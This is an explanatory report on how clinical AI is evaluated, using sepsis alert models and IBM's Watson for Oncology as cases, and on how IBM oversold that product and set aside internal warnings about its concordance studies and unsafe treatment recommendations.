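# How clinical AI was oversold and how internal warnings were set aside

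## What is clinical AI, and how is it tested?

Clinical AI is software that uses data about a patient to predict an illness, diagnose it or recommend a treatment. Much of it runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software a hospital uses to keep patient records and place orders. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 US hospitals and estimated that 70% used AI in 2025 to predict how inpatients would fare and 41% used it to recommend treatments.

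Companies have sold several clinical AI systems to hospitals before independent evaluators had shown that they worked. To judge those sales, readers need to know what the software does, who chooses it and what each kind of test can prove.

### Advice and alerts

A system that recommends treatment takes in the facts of a case, such as a tumour's type and stage, and returns a list of options. Doctors consult it when they have a decision to make. An alert system runs automatically. For example, Epic, the largest US vendor of health-record software, sells a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model computes a new risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the software notifies staff when a score reaches a set threshold.

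This difference affects how well testers can check each kind of system. They can check a sepsis alert against whether the patient develops sepsis. They cannot check treatment advice this way, because the patient receives one treatment and nobody sees how the others would have gone. Testers can compare the advice with what doctors chose, but that is a weaker standard.

### Who takes part in a purchase

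The vendor is the company that builds and sells the system. The buyer rarely has a single decision-maker. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* reports interviews with people in European hospitals, who described physicians, IT staff, procurement officers, lawyers, data-protection officers, finance departments and management as all having a part. Some physicians help test and choose a system, while others only use it.

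Glover, Pachamanova and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding "shiny objects" and heeding "red flags"*, followed technology purchases at one American academic medical centre with about 1,200 beds. About 20 people, including top executives, attended each meeting of its IT committee. The centre assessed proposals on the problem to be solved, strategic fit, risks, integration with the EHR, and costs against benefits. Buyers also considered the vendor's reputation. One participant, explaining the choice of a note-taking tool, took the vendor's leading market position as a sign that its products were "probably going to work", and the tool did work. The centre had also bought a messaging and scheduling tool partly because it considered the vendor a leader in its field, but it abandoned the tool after two years. Both examples come from a single hospital, and neither product predicted illness.

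Richwine and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their electronic health record system.

### The measures, in one example

Take 1,000 invented hospital admissions, of which 70 will develop a dangerous condition. An alert system watches all of them.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 56 of the 70 and misses 14. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. At 80% specificity, it leaves 744 of the other 930 unflagged and flags 186 by mistake. Staff therefore receive alerts on 242 patients, of whom 56, or 23%, have the condition. This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV).

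Although the example system has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, more than three in four of its alerts are wrong. Unaffected patients outnumber affected ones by 13 to 1, so wrongly flagging a fifth of the unaffected group produces far more false alerts than true ones. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider PPV more clinically relevant than sensitivity, because sensitivity starts from an outcome that nobody at the bedside knows yet. Accuracy is an even worse guide, since the example system classifies 800 of 1,000 patients correctly, while a system that never flagged anyone would classify 930 correctly.

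Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. Here is the same invented system at three settings:

| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63 | 7 | 372 | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Middle | 56 | 14 | 186 | 80% | 80% | 23% |
| High | 42 | 28 | 93 | 60% | 90% | 31% |

Going from the middle setting to the low one catches seven more patients and adds 186 false alarms, about 27 for each extra patient. Going from the middle setting to the high one avoids 93 false alarms but misses 14 more patients, a little under seven alarms for each. Which setting is right depends on how much needless work or treatment a caught case is worth, and no statistic can settle that. Van Calster and colleagues express the choice as a level of risk: a clinician who acts at a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions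 for every useful one. A ward that accepts nine would pick the middle setting, and one that accepts thirty would pick the low one, at least on paper. In practice, too many false alarms produce alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts, and staff then ignore some of the correct alerts for the 63 patients the low setting catches.

Vendors and researchers usually quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To compute it, an analyst plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each threshold and measures the area under the curve. Connecting the three settings above with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC measures only ranking, not how many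 false alarms a ward will get or what consequences they have. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each, about ten of them fall ill. If the example system gave every patient double the correct risk, it would predict 140 cases where 70 occur, and doctors who trusted the numbers would overtreat. Its AUROC would stay the same, because doubling every risk would not change the patients' ranking.

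All these figures also depend on choices unrelated to the model, such as the outcome label, which is the rule a study uses to decide whether a patient had the condition. Even experts disagree about which patients had it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which seven radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and were unanimous on 52.

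Evaluators also choose whether to score a model once per hospital stay or on each prediction it makes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the second version of Epic's model both ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. Judging each stay by its peak score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the scores hour by hour, which is closer to what a clinician on the ward experiences, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

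### The ladder of evidence

The cheapest test is one the vendor runs itself. Developers typically set aside some of their patient records, build the model on the rest and score it on the records they set aside. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training cases, but it cannot show how the model will perform elsewhere. The vendor also chooses the outcome label and the threshold, and decides whether to publish. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide in the BMJ, warns that performance often looks excellent in the development data but is much lower in a separate dataset, even one from the same population.

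Systems that give treatment advice can be tested with a concordance study, which counts how often their advice agrees with that of doctors. High agreement is some assurance that the advice is not outlandish, but it does not show that patients benefit. Repeating the doctors' mistakes raises a system's score, and improving on their advice lowers it. The percentage also treats all disagreements alike. If a system agrees with doctors 90% of the time, the other 10% might be harmless variations or might include a drug that would kill the patient. Even perfect agreement would not show why a hospital should pay for the system.

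In an external validation, people who did not build the system test it on patients whose records were not used to build it. Systems often perform worse in these tests. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart and vascular disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the developers' data to 0.64 in outside data. Only about a third of that drop arose because the outside patients resembled one another more, which makes them harder to rank. External validation can establish how accurate a system is in a particular place and period, but researchers mostly do it on old records, so it usually doesn't test whether the data arrive in time and in the right form on a working ward.

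A silent trial fills that gap. *STEP* (2026) defines it as running a frozen system on live clinical data in its intended setting while clinicians cannot see its predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how one revealed a failure at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which ones would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images but 0.50 on new patients in late 2020, when it flagged every kidney. No child's care depended on these predictions. The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was a change in file format from JPEG to PNG. After the team converted the files, the AUROC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached about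 0.91 in a second silent trial.

Silent trials vary a good deal in rigour. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the system's outputs against the clinical truth on site. Even a careful silent trial cannot show what clinicians will do when they see an alert.

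That last question is decisive because a risk score changes nothing for a patient until somebody acts on it, as *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) shows in a causal diagram. Only a controlled trial, which compares patients treated with and without the system, measures the effect on their health. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews two randomised trials of sepsis alerts in emergency departments. In one, with 598 patients, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. That trial paired the alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist, so these differences can't be attributed to the score alone. In the other trial, in Thailand,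 68% of patients got antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with 60% without it, though the median time was only four minutes shorter.

Trials can also produce conflicting results, and some don't measure patients' health. Another review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*, lists one controlled study in which sepsis monitoring was associated with lower mortality and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* collected 54 randomised trials of all kinds of medical AI. Forty reported a benefit on their main measure, but several of those measures tracked the process of care or patients' engagement rather than their health.

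Clinical AI products on sale vary widely in how rigorously they have been tested. Among eye-imaging systems, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found a randomised trial for LumineticsCore, only studies of past records for OphtAI, and no peer-reviewed evidence for DeepDee.

### Why a model may fail in the next hospital

Sometimes patients differ between hospitals. Suppose the invented system moves to a hospital where 20 in 1,000 admissions develop the condition instead of 70. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it flags 16 true cases and 196 false ones, and its PPV drops from 23% to under 8%. Real hospitals can differ by similar amounts. In one study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other hospitals.

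Measurements also differ, and a model can learn local habits that have little to do with disease. Researchers trained a model to find hip fractures on X-rays and got an AUROC of 0.78. When they compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient traits and on factors such as scanner model and order priority, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

A model's accuracy can also get worse over time. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from the start of the 2000s, it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, modestly above the actual rate of 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. A successful model can also seem less accurate than it is, because an alert that leads to effective treatment may prevent the event it predicted and then look like a false alarm.

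For these reasons Van Calster and colleagues recommend local validation, a test on the hospital's own patients, before a hospital uses a model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's revised sepsis model at four US health systems. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another, although each had tuned the model to its own past patients. A hospital that used another's threshold could give its staff too many alerts or miss far more cases than it expected.

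### Two cases

Watson for Oncology and the Epic Sepsis Model became the best-known examples of clinical AI products sold before the evidence supported them. Watson for Oncology was IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. The Epic Sepsis Model is an alert that hundreds of US hospitals adopted after its release in 2018. A 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured its AUROC at 0.63, well below the developer's figure. In both cases, it matters whether people inside the company or the hospitals had bad results and carried on anyway, or whether nobody had run the test that would have produced them.

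## What was Watson for Oncology, and what did IBM say it was?

Watson for Oncology sorted a cancer patient's possible treatments by how strongly it recommended each one. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, one of the world's most respected cancer hospitals. IBM began selling it around 2014 and had discontinued it by 2021.

The name came from a computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that customers then asked IBM for their own Watson, but the company had little to sell them. David Ferrucci, the scientist behind the machine, had warned colleagues that his team had built it to spot word patterns and predict quiz answers, and that it might fail a second-grade reading test. He recalled that this "wasn't the marketing message". Martin Kohn, a former chief medical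 scientist at IBM Research, recalled proposing narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, instead of cancer treatment. "I was told I didn't understand," Kohn said. Both men gave these accounts years later, and their warnings were judgements about what the technology could do, not test results. Kohn had also sounded different in public, calling cancer information "exactly the type of grand challenge IBM Watson can help address" in Memorial Sloan Kettering's 2012 announcement of the partnership.

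The partners at first described a system that would learn from patients. BioCentury's *IBM Corp., Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center deal* gives the aim as an "outcome and evidence-based" tool that would use cancer case histories, genomic data, guidelines and published research. In February 2013, IBM, Sloan Kettering and the insurer WellPoint began offering a first application for lung cancer (Fitzgerald, 2013, *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially*). In their press release, reproduced in Legit Reviews' *IBM Puts Watson Supercomputer To Work Fighting Cancer*, they said Watson had ingested two million pages of text and could sift through 1.5 million patient records, including outcomes. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, oncologists at the first two medical groups to adopt the product had not yet begun testing it.

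### From a patient's record to a coloured list

To use the finished product, someone first had to enter the patient's case. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* lists fields including the cancer's stage, laboratory results, earlier treatment, imaging, pathology and the patient's general fitness. IBM said the software could extract and summarise much of this from the text of patient records, although a clinician had to verify the result. Some hospitals entered the data by hand, as a trained oncology fellow did for every case in the Korean study *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*.

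Another Watson project had already failed at reading records automatically. Lohr reports, citing a public audit, that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over four years on its own Watson-based adviser and then shut it down. Watson struggled with doctors' notes and patient histories, and it lost access to patient data when the hospital changed its record system. IBM said this work was separate from Watson for Oncology.

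Once it had the case, the software either declined it as out of scope or returned a list within a minute. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, from a hospital in China, sets out the labels:

| Colour | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Recommended | A strong base of evidence supports the treatment |
| Amber or orange | For consideration | A doctor may judge it a suitable alternative |
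| Red | Not recommended | The patient has a specific contraindication, or strong evidence counts against the treatment |

Alongside the list, the software showed journal articles, drug information and open clinical trials. The articles had not produced the recommendation, though a doctor could easily assume they had. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, by Ross and Swetlitz (2017), two reporters at the medical news site STAT, is the fullest account of how the product worked (it was published in September 2017; the *Scientific American* reprint carries the wrong year). They found that the advice came from training by doctors at Sloan Kettering, and that the software searched the literature for material to support it.

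Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes entered a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the software recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy he normally kept for cancers that had. The study it displayed in support showed that taxanes worked in patients whose cancer *had* spread to the lymph nodes. The software did not explain its choices, so Kang could not tell whether the recommendation was a mistake or reflected a reason he had not thought of.

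About two dozen Sloan Kettering physicians trained Watson for Oncology. Ross and Swetlitz call it "essentially Memorial Sloan Kettering in a portable box" and say its recommendations came exclusively from those doctors. Other descriptions give published guidelines a larger role. A Dutch evaluation protocol, *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, describes the software as selecting treatments from consensus guidelines and then refining the selection through machine learning, with Sloan Kettering specialists as trainers. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a knowledge base that experts curated from US national guidelines and Sloan Kettering's expertise, with only limited machine learning. These accounts don't establish how much weight the guidelines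 carried, but in all three the hospital's specialists shaped how the software turned evidence into advice.

Building a product this way was slow, and after nearly six years of work it covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, told the reporters that a single conference presentation had recently changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. The software could not change that quickly because the trainers first had to enter the new literature and cases.

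### The bladder cancer session

Ross and Swetlitz sat in on one training meeting in Manhattan, where the team was preparing the software to advise on bladder cancer. Five IBM engineers sat across a table from three oncologists, who specialised in surgery, radiation, and chemotherapy and targeted drugs.

Within minutes they reached the hard question of what the software should recommend when a cancer has persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, but the surgeon, Tim Donahue, said the operation rarely cured such patients and, in his experience, was not associated with longer survival. Another was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation oncologist, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that they did not have a randomised trial to support every decision, and that "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence".

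The software needed an answer anyway, so the doctors worked through this and many other scenarios. A large body of evidence supported their choices in some, but in many others they were making a judgement call, or the right choice depended on what the patient wanted.

If they had settled on green for one of the two options, a doctor in another country would later have seen a green label, which officially meant a strong base of evidence, with a few articles beside it. The colour would not have shown whether the treatment had done better in large trials or three specialists had simply preferred it. Doctors with no bladder cancer experience, whom the product was supposed to help, would have most needed to know the difference.

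The plan for later sessions was to reinforce these choices with cases of real Sloan Kettering patients. That would still not have taught the software which treatments worked, because the training used what the hospital's doctors preferred and not whether the patients lived or died. (Internal IBM documents that STAT obtained in 2018 described the training cases as hypothetical ones.)

The trainers were open about this. Andrew Seidman, who led the session, called it "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that vast experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial, and that a doctor who rarely sees a particular cancer is better off with Sloan Kettering's judgement than without it. That argument has some merit, but a clinician writing for Science-Based Medicine objected that experience without trials can also keep useless treatments in use. He added that the hospital was choosing much of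 the literature as well as the recommendations, so its doctors would tend to pick articles that supported their views. Sloan Kettering also sees wealthier patients than most hospitals do, and more who have already been through several failed treatments, so its habits may not suit patients elsewhere.

### What IBM claimed

IBM's marketing described a more capable machine. An IBM sales representative said it could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. A system that repeats its trainers' preferences cannot do that, though it may suggest a treatment that is new to the doctor using it. IBM executives told Ross and Swetlitz that finding approaches new to medicine was a goal. Andrew Norden, a deputy health chief at IBM until August 2017, said the aim was to combine trial data with data on real patients so that Watson could one day pinpoint the best treatments on its own. Two months before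 he left, Norden said in a press release from IBM (2017) that new studies showed Watson technologies "doing what we expect them to do".

Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health division, rejected the suggestion that relying on one hospital had biased the product. "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have," she told the reporters, referring to patient cases and millions of articles. This was wrong for Watson for Oncology, because the articles did not determine its recommendations. More data could have helped only if it changed what the doctors taught the system. IBM later said that DiSanzo had been talking about Watson in general. She may have been, but the question was about Sloan Kettering's role, and Watson for Oncology was the product that Sloan Kettering had trained.

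This bias had practical effects. Researchers in South Korea reported that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment the software most often recommended for breast cancer. IBM replied that it had convened an international group of advisers and that hospitals could adapt the product to local practice, drug supply and cost. Sloan Kettering said that the literature it supplied included European journals. Adapting the software created a new difficulty at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, which added the Japanese guidelines its oncologists followed for stomach cancer. The manager of the hospital's Watson programme said that some of the oncologists then saw no point in having a computer repeat what they had just taught it.

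Customers described the product in the grandest terms. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, the head of thoracic oncology told patients that using the software was like getting "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, believed that its database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. Ross and Swetlitz blame IBM's lack of clarity for such misunderstandings. IBM did disclose who trained the product. *Jupiter Medical Center Implements Revolutionary Watson for Oncology*, the joint announcement with Jupiter printed in South Florida Hospital News, calls it "Watson for Oncology trained by Memorial Sloan Kettering" in its opening lines. It also promises "personalized, evidence-based cancer treatment", and a reader could see both phrases without realising that Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors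 were the source of the recommendations and had not just checked them.

IBM answered the STAT investigation on 5 September 2017 with a web page called "Watson and Cancer: Get the Facts". Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM publishes 'Get the Facts' webpage after STAT investigation* quotes the page's claim that "there is no question that we are having a positive impact". As support, IBM cited the number of hospitals and patients, early studies of Watson's agreement with doctors, and testimonials, none of which measure whether patients did better. Ross and Swetlitz write in a later account of their work, *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM's Watson supercomputer*, that the company never asked them for a correction.

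### The pressure to sell

When the investigation appeared, IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 consecutive quarters. Its managers hoped that Watson would bring in profits for decades, as the mainframe computer had. They valued the health care market at $200 billion over the next several years, second only to financial services at $300 billion. The health division employed 7,000 people, and IBM had spent more than $4 billion on companies that owned medical data, billing records and diagnostic images.

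Current and former insiders told Lohr that people from sales and services had dominated IBM's top management. They thought product specialists might have seen more clearly that Watson was a powerful but limited technology built for a quiz. They were explaining a failure in hindsight, and some still had business ties to IBM, but their account fits what happened to Ferrucci's warning.

The oncology product earned very little compared with these ambitions. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. Some also paid for consulting, and connecting the software to their medical records was expensive. According to the "Get the Facts" page, the software had supported 14,000 people. Even if hospitals had paid the highest fee for all of them, those fees would have totaled $14 million, less than a thousandth of the $20 billion analytics business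 that included Watson.

So Watson for Oncology was valuable to IBM mostly for its potential and its effect on the company's reputation. IBM's advertising centered on Watson, showing it in conversation with Serena Williams and Bob Dylan, and cancer was its most admired use. Bad news about Watson for Oncology could therefore cost IBM far more than the product earned in sales.

### Why IBM ran no clinical trial

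By September 2017 IBM had not run a controlled trial of Watson for Oncology, the only kind of test that measures the effect on patients' health. IBM said it had presented data at industry gatherings and in peer-reviewed journals. Ross and Swetlitz found only conference abstracts on the product, and all but one came from a paying customer, included IBM staff as authors, or both.

Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher who had written a book about AI in health care, explained why IBM had little incentive to run a trial. Regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require one before IBM sold the system, and hospitals were already using it. Choi called a trial "too risky" because a good result would therefore have gained the company little, while a marginal one would have been bad news for "the whole IBM".

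This reasoning holds even if everyone at IBM sincerely believed in the product. A manager who saw only a one-in-five chance of a disappointing result would still have risked the reputation of the company's flagship brand by running a trial, in return for sales it was already making. If hospitals had refused to buy without a trial, IBM would have had more reason to run one, because a good result would have opened the market. Choi, however, was an outsider describing the incentive, not reporting a decision. Ross and Swetlitz go further and write that the absence of independent studies was "by design", but the motive they give is the one Choi described. IBM executives told them that studies of the effect on doctors and patients were under way but that none was complete.

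Norden thought that IBM had not needed a trial before going to market. He said that doctors accept many practices that no randomised trial supports, and asked, "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" He thought the value of bringing the best information to a medical decision was just as obvious.

Norden was right that much of medicine has no trial behind it, and his own product's trainers had said the same about bladder cancer. But the parachute is a poor comparison. Parachutes don't need a trial because their effect is enormous and obvious, whereas Watson for Oncology usually made a small difference or none. When the STAT reporters visited Jupiter, the software recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. If software changes treatment only occasionally, any effect on survival will be too small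 for doctors to notice in daily practice, and trials exist to detect small effects. In using the phrase "the best information", Norden also assumed that the software's advice was the best available, which was the point in dispute.

His argument is stronger for hospitals with no cancer specialists. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had none. Nan Chen, who managed the Bangkok programme and whose company was the Mongolian hospital's majority owner, said its doctors followed the software's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Sloan Kettering's preferences may well have been much better than a generalist's guess. But those doctors were the least able to spot a bad recommendation, and Norden himself told the reporters that no computing system was ready for use "without a measure of expert human oversight". A trial would have been most informative in a hospital like this, because the possible benefit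 and harm were both large.

Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, argued that a company should have to prove such a system is safe and effective before selling it. But Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson programme at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, argued for starting early because AI was coming to every field of medicine. His prediction may be correct, but it gives no reason to think that this product helped.

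### The end of the product

IBM kept extending the software after the 2017 investigation. A year later, Advisory Board (2018) quoted the company as saying it had issued 11 software releases in twelve months, with national guidelines for cancers from colon to liver. IBM was then responding to a second STAT story, about internal documents that recorded unsafe recommendations. IBM told the reporters that the product was bringing in substantial business, but on the morning the story ran, a top IBM executive told an internal meeting that the product had missed its revenue goals, according to Ross and Swetlitz.

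The increase in IBM's reported figures between 2017 and 2018 is easy to misread as fast growth in Watson for Oncology, because the later totals include other products. In September 2017 the company reported more than 50 hospitals and 14,000 people. In August 2018 John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, gave totals of 230 hospitals and health organisations and 84,000 patients. The full text in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* shows that Kelly's totals combined Watson for Oncology with two other products: a tool for matching patients to clinical trials, and Watson for Genomics, which interpreted tumour DNA. Both of his specific examples of benefit, from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the University of North Carolina, concerned the genomics tool.

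Kelly was replying to the *Wall Street Journal*, which had reported that more than a dozen partners and clients had halted or shrunk oncology projects with Watson. He said the article distorted and ignored facts, and that physicians around the world had told the newspaper of benefits to patients. WRAL TechWire, a news site in North Carolina, reported both the Journal's account and Kelly's reply.

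IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020. Lohr reported in July 2021 that the company had also shelved Watson for Oncology, but gave no separate date.

On 21 January 2022, IBM and the investment firm Francisco Partners announced that the firm would buy data and analytics assets from IBM's health division. Francisco Partners' statement (2022) lists databases, a drug reference called Micromedex and imaging software, among other products, but does not mention Watson for Oncology. It also omits the price, which was reportedly more than $1 billion (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). IBM kept the core Watson technology and presented the sale as a step towards focusing on cloud computing and AI.

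## What did IBM's own specialists find, and what happened to their findings?

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported that IBM's medical specialists and its customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from Watson for Oncology. The article, published on 25 July, quoted two slide decks that Andrew Norden, a cancer doctor who was then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had presented on 26 June and 27 July 2017. The decks went to much of the division's management. STAT's reporters saw portions of them, and later press coverage relies on what they quoted.

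### What Norden told IBM's managers

The June deck dealt with the evidence for the product. IBM's main scientific argument was that the software agreed with doctors in a series of concordance studies. Norden told managers that the design of these studies "makes negative findings unlikely". He expected sophisticated buyers to want prospective evidence that the software improved compliance with guidelines, saved money or raised scores on quality measures, and he thought it was unlikely to do any of these in its current form.

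This senior IBM doctor did not conclude that IBM should run the study. IBM was already selling the system around the world, and he warned on a slide that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best and have serious adverse business consequences at worst". The investor Yoon Sup Choi later described the same calculation from outside the company.

STAT does not give Norden's reasons for criticising the studies, but a study at Manipal Hospitals in India shows how a concordance study can lean towards agreement. Watson at first agreed with the hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists, on 73% of 638 breast cancer cases. Because the board's decisions were two years old, it reviewed the cases in the light of newer science, and agreement rose to 90%. Norden himself reported both figures in December 2016, in IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, as a sign that Watson had kept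 up with the science. That may be right, because cancer treatment does change in two years. But if a board reviews only the disagreements, the agreement rate can only rise or stay the same.

The scoring rule also made agreement more likely. The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* explains that the study counted a match with any treatment the software labelled "recommended" or "for consideration". A list with one "recommended" treatment and three "for consideration" has four chances to include the doctors' choice.

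Disagreement with doctors was not counted against Watson, although agreement was counted in its favour. In metastatic breast cancer, agreement was only 45%, but Norden wrote in the same post that "Watson wasn't wrong". He explained that the doctors had often overridden good recommendations because of a patient's individual circumstances. Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* gives another defence of imperfect scores, that adding AI would have little value if the software and the doctors always agreed.

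IBM published some of the low agreement scores, including 49% for certain stomach cancer cases in South Korea. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) contrasts quite low agreement in some places with rates of up to 96% in studies IBM supported. In an unpublished Danish study the rate was about 33%, according to the Scientific American reprint of STAT's first investigation, and the hospital decided not to buy the system.

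The July deck also covered how the software was trained. According to Norden, one or two doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering taught it about each type of cancer, although STAT's reporters had seen three at the bladder cancer session. The doctors used "synthetic" cases, which were patients they had made up. The number of cases for eight cancers ranged from 106 for ovarian to 635 for lung, and nobody had asked a statistician how many the software needed.

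Even 635 cases is not many for lung cancer. If the right treatment depended on only five facts about a patient, each with four possible values, there would be 1,024 combinations. A system that learns can generalise, so it doesn't need an example of each one. But an unusual combination that makes a normally good drug dangerous might appear once in the training cases, or never.

Norden also reported that the hospital's recommendations differed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a standard reference for US oncologists, and sometimes reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". A leading cancer hospital may have good reasons to depart from guidelines, but the green labels did not show where it had done so.

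Customers also complained, including doctors at hospitals that helped IBM promote the product. One doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida described it to IBM executives in obscene terms and added, "We can't use it for most cases." Developers and oncologists inside the company had confided to Norden that the product was "very limited".

He proposed two fixes. IBM could add enough cases to reflect how Memorial Sloan Kettering actually treated patients, with a statistician helping to set the minimum number. Or it could base the advice on standard guidelines, adapt them to each country, and mark where the hospital preferred something else.

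### A drug that causes bleeding, for a patient who was bleeding

STAT describes only one dangerous recommendation in detail. The software recommended combination chemotherapy with bevacizumab (Avastin) for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding.

Tumours need a blood supply, and many release a protein called VEGF that makes new blood vessels grow. Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks VEGF. Healthy vessels also use VEGF to maintain and repair themselves, so the drug can cause bleeding or make it harder to stop. This is especially dangerous in the lung, where a tumour may lie against a large vessel and blood can flood the airways. Genentech (2007), the drug's maker, reported on its label that 31% of patients with squamous lung cancer, one of the main types, had coughed up blood severely or fatally on chemotherapy with Avastin, compared with 2.3% of patients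 with other non-small-cell lung cancers.

STAT does not report the man's tumour type or where he was bleeding, but the drug was wrong for him either way because its label warned of severe or fatal haemorrhage. This was a boxed warning, the most prominent kind the US drug regulator, the FDA, requires. It stayed on the label until 20 June 2019 (OptumRx, 2019), so it applied throughout these events.

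Chemotherapy with bevacizumab was an established option for many lung cancer patients who were not bleeding. The software had apparently picked a reasonable treatment for a typical patient and failed to rule it out for this one, although it had a red label for such contraindications. An experienced oncologist would very probably have rejected the advice, but a hospital without cancer specialists, such as UB Songdo in Mongolia, had much less protection against such an error.

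Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. It argued that this "underscores the importance of testing". Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson Health refutes media reports that its product is failing* reports that DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, gave the same account on 6 August 2018 and blamed the press for a "misimpression". She said the testing was meant to improve the product and stressed that the treatment decision always belonged to the doctor and patient.

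The hospital had a good point, because testing is supposed to find errors. But IBM was already selling this product, so it matters which version the testers used. If it was an unreleased version, they may have caught the error before it reached a hospital. If it was the version on sale, any doctor who entered a similar patient's details could have received the same advice. Neither the hospital nor DiSanzo specified the version in the statements that STAT and Becker's quote. The reply also addresses only one example, while the decks described several and credited some of them to customers, who used the product on sale.

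STAT reported no deaths and found no mention of patient harm in the documents. Other outlets made stronger claims. Healthcare Dive reported that no patients had died as a result of the advice, and Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, wrote that no patients were harmed. The lack of any mention of harm can't establish either claim, particularly when reporters have seen only parts of the documents. There is no public evidence that the software injured anyone, and no published study that looked for such injuries.

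### Why train on made-up patients?

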